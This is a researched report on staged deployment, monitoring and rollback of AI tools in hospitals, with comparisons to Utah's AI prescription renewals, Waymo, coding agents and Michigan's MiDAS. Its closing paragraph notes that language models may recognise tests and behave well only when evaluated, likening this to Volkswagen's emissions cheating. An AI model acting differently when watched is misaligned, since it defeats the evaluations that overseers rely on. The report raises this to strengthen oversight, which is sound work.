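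None of these bodies requires a hospital to deploy AI in stages. Device law in both places requires approval before sale and some monitoring afterward, but a hospital that buys an approved product can start using it everywhere the next day. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that in Germany, works councils, which represent employees, may also have to agree to new AI tools. Elsewhere, the steps between purchase and full use are mostly up to the hospital. This is worrying because in the Medi-Span study, the same product performed very differently once hospitals had set it up.

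### The case for moving faster

Every check an institution must pass before the next stage delays a tool that might already help patients, and the harm from delay grows as AI improves. In a hypothetical test on simulated emergency cases, an AI system reaches the right diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors working without it.

If only a tenth of that 33-point gap carried over into practice, an emergency department with 5,000 uncertain diagnoses a year would get about 165 more of them right. A nine-month process of committees and silent trials would therefore mean about 124 fewer correct diagnoses, and some of the patients affected would die or suffer lasting injury. Committees have more reason to fear approving a bad tool than delaying a good one, because harm from a new tool may lead to an inquiry, while nobody investigates harm from a delay as a failure of the gate.

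The delay also harms patients who already have the worst care the most. Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed 22 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare and found that they often assume extensive resources. A large teaching hospital can staff a committee and run a silent trial, but a rural clinic with no specialist may take years to meet the same conditions, if it ever does, even though it may gain far more from the tool. Meanwhile, its clinicians may consult a public chatbot on their phones with no monitoring.

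These are good arguments, and saying that safety comes first doesn't answer them, because waiting isn't safe either. But a test like this measures how the system performs alone, not whether doctors who see its advice make better decisions about real patients. The Nigerian health workers were poor at choosing which suggestions to follow, and the kidney-injury alert did not help patients. We therefore don't know how much of the gap, if any, would carry over to patient care.

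How long a hospital should wait depends on how likely the tool is to fail there and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose a tool prevents ten serious errors a month if it works locally and causes ten a month if it doesn't. A four-month silent trial costs 40 prevented errors if the tool works. If it doesn't, and the hospital would otherwise have taken a year to notice, a trial that catches the fault avoids 120 errors. The trial is worthwhile when

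q × 120 > (1 − q) × 40

where q is the chance that the tool fails locally. That means any chance above 25%. But if good monitoring would reveal the failure within two months of a launch, the trial avoids only 20 errors, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 67%.

An institution that wants to move faster should invest in monitoring and rollback, because they make a shorter trial reasonable. It can also work on several conditions at once. A hospital can name a decision-maker in a day, and it can train staff and set up incident reports while the silent trial runs. The argument for speed is strongest when a tool is cheap, easy to switch off, and meant for places where patients would otherwise see nobody qualified. It is much weaker when a tool starts treatment without a clinician's approval, because the harm may be done before monitoring detects it.

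### Do gates work, and do they hold?

No study has shown that hospitals using readiness frameworks harm fewer patients than hospitals that don't. Legara and colleagues say their framework needs testing by independent teams in other sectors and countries, and Yousef and colleagues describe theirs as unvalidated. The frameworks might measure how well an institution writes documents rather than how ready it is.

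An organization with many sites could test whether low readiness scores predict safety problems. VA, for example, plans 26 more go-lives in 2027. It could have an outside team score each hospital's readiness a month before launch, without showing the scores to the people who later count safety problems. If low scores don't predict more problems, VA could drop the score. Twenty-six hospitals would be enough to detect only a strong relationship, but the test would still provide better evidence than any of these frameworks has now.

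Until someone does this, the case for gates rests on the failures they would probably have caught, such as the kidney model and the VA's lost orders. These failures are reasonable support for the individual conditions in the table, but weaker support for long scorecards, whose extra items take staff time and are not based on similar failures.

The second objection is that institutions relax their gates when a deadline approaches. VA's 2022 expansion, for example, went ahead despite known problems. A checklist can also become a formality. A committee can't hold back a tool it doesn't know about, and *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had an AI committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools they were running.

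Legara and colleagues note that problems often emerge after a pilot has started, when the institution has committed money and turning back is politically difficult. A hospital can avoid some of this difficulty with a contract that ties payment to passing each gate, so that a delay doesn't leave it paying for unused software. Managers can announce a range of dates instead of one. The hospital can also publish its conditions before the stage begins and its results afterwards, including any condition it waived and who waived it. Leapfrog publishes hospitals' results, and pass rates have risen, though nobody has shown how much of the rise is due to publicity.

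A leader can still go ahead before every condition is met, and sometimes that is right. If a hospital's old system is failing, launching a new one with two conditions unmet may be safer than waiting. But whoever decides should have to write down which conditions are unmet, what could go wrong as a result, and when the hospital will check.

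## What should be watched after expansion, and when should a system be pulled back?

A system that has passed every gate can still fail later because the patients change, its data feed breaks, someone updates the software, or staff change how they work. Each failure shows up in different measurements, and some hardly show up unless someone looks for them.

### When the patients change

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts after nurses reported getting too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, at most one per patient per day.

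| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but their absence alone can't explain the rise in alerts. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, losing them would have raised the share of patients flagged to only 14% by the third week, and the number of alerts would not have risen. The remaining patients must have been sicker on average, or at least have been rated sicker by the model.

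Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert about a COVID-19 patient could prompt the wrong response. Pausing the alerts was reasonable if nurses could not keep up, although it removed a possible warning for patients with ordinary sepsis.

### When the data feed or the software changes

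In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures in the Brigham's old, home-built record system. They estimated how many alerts each rule would normally have produced, allowing for the date and for weekends, and compared the estimate with the actual number.

| What changed | What went wrong | Estimated error | Duration |
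|---|---|---|---|
| The internal code for amiodarone, a heart drug | Reminders to test thyroid function did not appear for new users of the drug | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years |
| A service that sorts drugs into classes failed after a server restart | Doctors saw advice to start aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |
| Someone edited the rule for lead tests in two-year-olds, apparently by accident | The reminders stopped | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
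| A software upgrade tidied the code that handles reminders | Wrong reminders of many kinds appeared | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |

The amiodarone failure was hard to see because it developed slowly. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients got the new code, which the rule did not recognize, but their reminders were not due until they had taken the drug for a year. The total number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the alert to others.

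The lead-test rule had gained two conditions, on sex and smoking status, with no values filled in. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule never fired. The team found this only after graphing the history of all 201 active alerts.

Staff quickly reported the extra alerts that appeared after the upgrade, such as those recommending a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Nobody reported the missing alerts, presumably because doctors have little reason to notice when a reminder does not appear.

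These figures count alerts, and one patient could account for several. Wright and colleagues did not measure harm. They also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of clinical software at US healthcare organizations, 27 of whom had experienced a malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine from ongoing testing. The sample was small and not representative, but the results suggest that the Brigham was not unusual.

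### When staff get used to the help

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Because a randomized trial was under way, the software was on only some days. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors got used to it.

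Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Over about the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The software may have caused only part of this, or none of it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many of these examinations in the second period. Rushed doctors may find less, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any additional growths the doctors missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones.

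A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after adjustment their later results were about the same as at the start. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

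Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. That evidence is too limited to assume that skills will decline, but it justifies measuring them.

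Even a temporary loss of skill would matter during an outage. It would also distort trials by lowering the unaided performance against which AI is compared. In the second Polish period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without, but they had found them in 28.4% before the software arrived.

### Why a successful warning can look false

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid that keep the patient's blood pressure from falling, the warning looks just like a false alarm in the record.

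The first sepsis example in this reference can show the size of the problem if we assume that treatment can prevent the event. Of 10,000 patients, 200 would have the event without extra treatment. The system flags 160 of them and 980 who would not.

| Events prevented among flagged patients | Events recorded | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80% | 14.0% |
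| 80 | 120 | 67% | 7.0% |
| 120 | 80 | 50% | 3.5% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. If a hospital switched it off whenever its positive predictive value fell below 5%, it would be switched off only in the last row, where it was preventing the most harm.

Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients. If doctors withhold treatment from patients the model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will look accurate.

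Retraining on such records can make a good model worse. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates may remove useful signals. In the example above, a retrained model could learn that the patients its own warnings had saved were never at much risk.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to hide a random share of alerts and track what happens to the patients they concern. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this amounts to a permanent or repeated trial and gets harder to justify once the alerts are part of standard care. A hospital could limit the risk by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, for events that are mild or that staff would soon notice anyway.

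Even then, hiding alerts allows some preventable events. Suppose 500 alerts a month are just above the threshold, 5% of them are real, and staff can prevent half of the real events. Hiding one in ten of these alerts for a year would hide 600 and allow about 15 preventable events. The hospital would learn the alerts' positive predictive value to within about 1.7 percentage points, but it would learn little about the alerts for its sickest patients. This trade-off may be acceptable when the preventable event is a missed blood test, but not when it is a cardiac arrest.

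Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the prevented events instead and adding them back:

True positive predictive value = (recorded events among flagged patients + prevented events) ÷ flagged patients

In the middle row of the table, this is (80 + 80) ÷ 1,140, or 14%. To estimate the number prevented, a hospital needs to know how the system changed the use of treatment and how well that treatment works. The method recovered the correct figures in simulations, but with real patients it depends on accounting for every important difference between those who were treated and those who weren't, which nobody can fully check. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

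Some measures avoid most of the problem. If the system affects care only through its alerts, it doesn't change the share of unflagged patients who remain well. Reviewers can also read charts to judge whether a patient was already getting worse when an alert appeared.

A system's performance is easier to measure when treatment doesn't erase the evidence of what the system looks for. A brain bleed, for example, is still visible on the original scan after treatment. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief from May, describes a way to monitor software that detects such bleeds. Five independently built models read the same scan as the software, and the monitor shows how many agree with it. When few agree, the radiologist knows to look more closely. The hospital can run the monitor without access to the inner workings of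 the commercial product.

The team tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. Warnings about low agreement improved accuracy enough to outweigh the false alarms when the main software reported a bleed, but the false alarms often outweighed the gain when it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare. The monitor also performed unevenly across groups defined by sex, age and race. Each new use needs its own labelled scans. All six models could miss the same subtle bleed, so agreement does not prove accuracy. The brief's evidence comes from the team that built the monitor, so a hospital should test it locally before relying on it.

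### A monitoring plan

There is little evidence about which monitoring works best. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* included 18 studies, but few monitored systems in live use, and none tested in a trial whether monitoring helps patients. Several of the studies show that tracking overall accuracy is not enough. In one, predicted risks became less reliable even though the model still ranked patients about as well as before. In another, the data changed meaningfully but overall performance did not obviously change.

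Regulators leave most of the details of monitoring to others. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

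The plan below is for a hypothetical ward warning system that produces about 40 alerts a day. Its thresholds are illustrative, and each hospital would need to adjust them. "Restrict" means using the system on fewer wards, raising its alert threshold or hiding one type of alert.

| Measure | Frequency | Owner | Investigate | Restrict | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts and share of patients flagged | Daily, using seven-day averages | Software lead | 25% above or below normal | 50% above normal, or staff answer late | Double the normal level, and staff can't keep up |
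| Invented patients with known correct results | Nightly and after every change | Software lead | One wrong result | One type of alert keeps failing | Several types fail |
| Missing or late data | Hourly | Data team | 5% of patients affected | 10% affected | 25% affected, or an essential input is lost |
| Share of valid alerts that staff act on | Monthly | Clinical lead | 10 points below the level at launch | 20 points below | No better than when alerts were hidden |
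| Missed cases, overall and by patient group | Quarterly | Quality team | Sensitivity 10 points below target | 20 points below target | Staff do as well without the system |
| Staff performance without the system | Twice a year | Head of department | Any clear fall | A second sample confirms the fall | Only with extra checks in place |
| Reports of harm | Daily | Safety officer | Any report | One serious injury that the system probably contributed to | A second such injury, or a dangerous fault that could recur at once |

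Averaging alert counts over seven days prevents many false alarms. If 40 alerts a day arrive at random, the daily count will be at least 25% above or below normal on about one day in eight by chance. A seven-day average will almost never be that far off.

The hospital should track the share of patients flagged as well as the number of alerts. Two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of alerts across the 24 hospitals was only about 13% higher than in the week of that case, but the share of patients flagged had risen by more than half. If Michigan followed the average, that rise in the share would have led to restrictions under this plan at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

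The baseline for "normal" should include figures from the same month a year earlier, because a baseline that updates every week would have fallen along with the amiodarone reminders. Testers should also re-enter the test patients' drugs from time to time, because a stored patient with the old amiodarone code would have kept passing the test.

Missed cases take longer to measure. With four real cases a week, a hospital needs about nine weeks for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%. Reviewers also need to check patients the system did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has classed as normal, because reports of harm from medical devices are usually too few to rely on. User ratings are no substitute, since they became scarce as the Brussels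 chat assistant spread.

Vendors should share responsibility for monitoring with hospitals. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, and they suggest that the American College of Radiology could oversee it through accreditation. This would help small hospitals most. Hospitals would still need their own measures, because a vendor can't easily see that a ward is short of nurses or that staff have stopped acting on alerts.

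### When should an update go back a stage?

An updated system should return to the earliest stage whose evidence the update calls into question. A new model, or one retrained on new data, needs tests on past data and another silent trial, because the old accuracy figures may no longer apply. If the vendor replaces the language model behind a tool, the hospital should treat the change as a new model even if the screen looks the same. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, recommends re-evaluating some kinds of tool at least once a year and warns against assuming that a new version's benefits will carry over to every site.

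The silent trial can often be shorter the second time. The hospital can run both versions on the same patients and review only the cases where they disagree. If the versions disagree on 3% of 5,000 patients, the hospital reviews 150 charts. This comparison shows which version is better, but it won't reveal cases that both miss.

A new threshold or a change in how data reach the model needs a shorter check on recent records, including a new count of alerts. If the change affects who receives an alert or whether it interrupts them, the system should go back to limited live use, since a silent trial can't test how people respond.

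Small repairs are harder to classify. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a study of AI for breast X-rays, changes to the model's architecture required a full test of its accuracy, but corrections to coding errors did not. Repeating a full trial for every correction would discourage developers from fixing faults. But the Brigham's worst flood of alerts came from an upgrade that was only meant to make the code easier to maintain. Every change should therefore at least be tested on a fixed set of test patients, including some who should trigger no alerts, such as the two-month-old boy.

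*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update have a recorded version, a responsible approver and a rollback plan. It also recommends finding the cause of a problem before considering retraining, rather than retraining automatically in response to drift. If the amiodarone rule had been a machine-learning model, retraining it might have hidden a broken code that someone should repair. A rollback plan works only if the old version is still available, so a hospital that uses a vendor's online model should secure access to that version in the contract, along with advance notice of changes.

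### Switching off and retiring a system

At every hour, someone on duty should have the authority to switch the system off without waiting for a committee. The hospital also has to tell staff when the system is off, or they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

Switching a system off may not restore the care patients received before launch. If the Polish result reflects a real loss of attention, removing the software would at first leave patients with a detection rate of 22.4%, not the 28.4% recorded before launch. A hospital may need a second reader or more frequent checks for a few weeks. Regular sessions without the system would show how much extra help is needed.

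Permanent retirement has received much less attention than launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many studies said rules were needed for retiring models, but there was limited direct evidence of how hospitals do it. Hiraoka, Kawamura and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer*, advise setting exit criteria, which are the levels of drift, bias or unreliable risk estimates at which a hospital will roll a tool back. Hospitals can use these criteria to identify a tool that has become worse, but not one that still works as designed and no longer helps because clinical practice has improved.

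An expiry date would deal with that case. A hospital could approve each system for two years and switch it off unless its owner shows that it still adds something to current care. Usually the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove a system, and under that arrangement the Brigham retired at most two alerts a month while thousands kept running. Owners might treat renewal as routine paperwork, so it should require a fresh sample of charts. Hospitals that retire a system could also publish their reasons and what happened to patients in the following months.

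## Do the lessons hold for more autonomous AI and for institutions outside medicine?

Most of the evidence so far comes from software that advises a professional, who can ignore it. That evidence is a less certain guide to software that acts without waiting for approval, and to fields where no professional checks the software's decisions on behalf of the people affected.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

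Utah is testing Doctronic's AI software, which may eventually renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. The pilot began in January 2026, according to the trade publisher TechTarget. Utah waived some of its rules for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed in October 2025. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

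To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software checks a record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The original list of drugs eligible for renewal had about 190 common medications.

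The agreement reduces physicians' checks in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals that a physician checks | Timing of the check | Original length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | All | Afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5% to 10% each month | Afterwards | No fixed end |

The state later tightened the condition for leaving phase 1. Each group of drugs now has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about how well the AI handles blood thinners. Doctronic must also meet its benchmarks and get the office's approval. But the agreement's phase plan names the benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting pass marks, so outsiders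 can't tell what result would keep a group of drugs in phase 1.

A pilot as small as 250 renewals can miss a rare danger. If the AI makes a serious error in one renewal in 1,000, the pilot has only a 22% chance of including one.

### What physicians' agreement can and can't show

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

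Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results the state published in May from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

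The 97% figure favors the tool because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. If second reviewers had also checked the renewals the first had approved and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of all renewals. The choice of figure could decide whether a tool advances. Utah's newer pilots, in which AI recommends treatment for a few minor conditions, require at least 95% agreement. A tool with Doctronic's results would fail that test if agreement meant the first physician's 91% approval rate, but would pass if it meant the 97% rate that includes second opinions.

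The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. According to the office's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians can agree and both be wrong, especially when they rely on the same incomplete information.

Reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have got worse but the patient doesn't mention it and the dispensing record doesn't show it, the physician has no more chance of noticing than the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It considered requiring either access to each patient's health record or a free telehealth appointment,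 but decided that Doctronic should only recommend these because a requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

The office thought a requirement would add little safety, mainly because the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most and because physicians were still checking every renewal. The first reason is doubtful because the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for patients taking several drugs on the list, including two common blood thinners. The second reason applies only to phase 1, and an institution shouldn't use a temporary safeguard to justify leaving out one it will need later.

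The state's response to its own medical board had the same problem. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused to suspend the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) based its defense on physicians' review of every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it doesn't address the risks of phase 2. The board is only advisory, so the state still decides whether the pilot advances, though it has since set up a working group with the board.

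The American College of Physicians also objects to letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. But a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of a drug they need. The office's memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Slow renewals can explain only some of those deaths, and the pilot has not yet been shown to get more patients to take their drugs.

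Doctronic may also change the system before it advances. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found many of its referrals too cautious. If it does, the phase 1 results will come from a more cautious system than the one that later works without prior checks. As in a silent trial, the changed version should be tested on new cases before anyone relies on it.

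### Who answers for an autonomous renewal?

A physician's name appears on every renewal, even when no physician has looked at it first. The office says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, but the signed agreement with Doctronic suspends enforcement of several of those standards against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company would bear the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has.

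Utah has applied lessons from its first attempt to newer pilots for minor conditions, in which two physicians must at first approve every prescription. Under a rollback rule written in advance, a severe adverse event immediately returns the system to full physician review. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

Utah has meanwhile approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, October 6, 2026). Doctronic's first term ended in October, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

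Hospitals don't have to deploy everything that regulators permit. In October, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems were still ruling out some uses of AI.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has expanded by city and by type of road. This let California withdraw permission for one kind of driving without stopping the whole service. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

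Fortune reported these events in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), along with the company's safety figures. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but few hospital systems have one that counts injury crashes or similar harms rather than process measures and compares them with a human baseline over so much use.

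The freeway incidents are consistent with that figure, because an average over all driving can be excellent even if the cars handle one rare situation badly. Similarly, a sepsis model can do well overall but fail in a small group of patients. California was right to act on the incidents without waiting for a crash.

Hospitals could copy this arrangement. If a hospital approves a tool separately for each ward, type of patient and kind of action, it can withdraw one permission and keep the rest. Utah's rule for groups of drugs works the same way. But the nationwide pause shows a limit of expanding by place. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault that appears in one state may exist in cars in every state.

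### Do people read what a coding agent asks them to approve?

AI coding agents write and run software, and many ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests.

This looks like the override rates for drug alerts and, like them, can't show whether users judge each request or click without reading.

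A drug alert appears because the software has detected a possible problem, whereas an AI agent's permission request often appears just because the action is of a certain type, such as running a command, even if nothing seems wrong. Most requests are therefore probably harmless, and a high approval rate is less worrying than a high override rate for serious drug warnings. But users who approve harmless requests all day have the same reason as clinicians to stop reading them.

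Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That could be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the figures come from the company that sells the product and don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

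A better test would adapt Leapfrog's use of invented patients. An employer could occasionally insert a request that nobody should approve, block it from running, and count how many users refuse it. The hospital evidence also favours asking for approval less often. An agent that works on a separate copy of the files can make most changes without permission, so the user can focus on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a live database.

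### Courts, newsrooms and benefit offices

Professionals outside medicine can often choose not to open an AI tool. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, call the choice to consult a tool regularly "adoption". They distinguish it from "reliance", which is how often people replace their own judgement with the tool's. Most research on alerts concerns something closer to reliance, because hospital staff can't easily avoid an alert that interrupts them.

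The researchers interviewed 16 people in journalism, law, medicine, and public health and welfare. Four things influenced whether people used AI: their own background, what they thought of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects they expected on others. Uses also varied by field. Journalists, lawyers and public servants often used AI to search and organize large collections of documents, but doctors did not necessarily do so. Lawyers avoided using it to tailor messages to particular people, unlike those in the other fields.

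One of the legal interviewees pointed out that when a court uses an AI score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the defence can't cross-examine the score as it could an expert witness. Hospital studies rarely consider this problem, but a court pilot has to test whether the people affected can challenge a result, as well as whether judges find it useful.

The study is useful for finding questions, but it can't show how common any view is. Only two of the 16 interviewees worked in law, and the researchers measured no outcomes. Its distinction still matters for staged deployment. A pilot of an optional tool should record who never opens it, because results from enthusiastic users may not apply to everyone else.

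Outcome data exist for a system that acted by itself, the MiDAS software that Michigan's unemployment agency began using in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant questions, often through an online account that people no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the software could issue a fraud finding without any human review. The agency then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times that amount.

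The agency later reviewed its findings from the period up to August 2015. It found errors in 85% of the about 40,000 that the software had made alone and 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much human review helped. But 44% is a high error rate, and it shows that putting a person somewhere in the process doesn't guarantee a sound decision.

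A small silent trial would have exposed this. If staff had checked the first 20 automatic findings before the agency sent them out, they would have found about 17 to be wrong. Appeals were a poor substitute, because people who never saw the questions might not learn of the accusation until the agency took their money. As with the Brigham's missing reminders, the people best placed to report the fault often didn't know about it.

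### Which lessons transfer most easily

The lessons from hospitals apply best where software advises a professional, someone can count its errors, and managers can switch it off without lasting damage. A coding agent meets all three conditions if it works on a copy of the files and a programmer reviews the result.

A court risk score advises a judge, but its errors are hard to detect. The court can see whether a released defendant reoffends, but it never learns what a detained one would have done. A hospital has the same difficulty when treatment prevents the event that a model predicted. With MiDAS, no professional received the system's advice in most cases. Its errors also stayed hidden, and switching it off did not repay the people it had accused.

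The lesson about readiness matters more where a condition is missing. An institution that can't count errors in ordinary use has to pay for independent checks on a sample of cases, and one that can't reverse an action needs stronger evidence before letting the software take it.

### Where hospital methods need changing

Any safeguard that depends on someone noticing a fault later is weaker when the AI acts quickly. If an agent makes 100 decisions an hour and 1% are wrong, 24 errors accumulate between daily checks, compared with one between hourly checks. Utah's phase 2 has this weakness because a physician's later review protects the patient only if it happens before the drug does harm. Limited live use still makes sense for fast systems, but the limit should cover the number and kind of actions as well as the number of sites. The institution can also delay actions that are hard to reverse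 until someone has checked them.

Open-ended tasks are harder to test silently. A prescription renewal has two main outcomes, so physicians can compare the AI's choice with their own. An agent that handles a benefits appeal might write to an employer, read the reply and then decide what to do next. If a silent trial blocks the letter, no reply arrives, so the trial can test little beyond the first step. Evaluators can simulate the reply, but then the data is no longer live. Institutions can still grant permissions one at a time. The agent could first draft letters for staff to send, then send routine ones itself, and only later make decisions.

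Frequent model changes can make a trial's results out of date before it ends. A 16-week silent trial would never finish on a single version if the vendor replaced the model every 12 weeks, so fixed versions and side-by-side comparisons become more important. Lessons about staff last longer than accuracy figures because a new model doesn't change how many nurses a ward has or get people to read requests they have learned to ignore.

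A fault in a shared model can also reach every institution at once. Expanding site by site protects people only while the other sites are not yet using the faulty version. If a vendor updates 1,000 sites together and the update causes one serious error a day at each, there will be 2,000 errors in two days. Releasing it to ten sites first would limit that to 20. Limiting exposure still helps, but the vendor has to do it for every update, and the institutions need a common place to report faults. Buying a second tool built on the same model gives little protection, because both may make the same mistake.

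The most serious difference is that some AI systems may change their behaviour when they are being tested. A sepsis model calculates the same score whether or not anyone can see it, but a language model can sometimes recognize a test from its contents, so good behaviour there may not continue in real use. In a simpler version of this problem, Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to reduce pollution during official tests, and researchers uncovered the deception by measuring emissions on the road.

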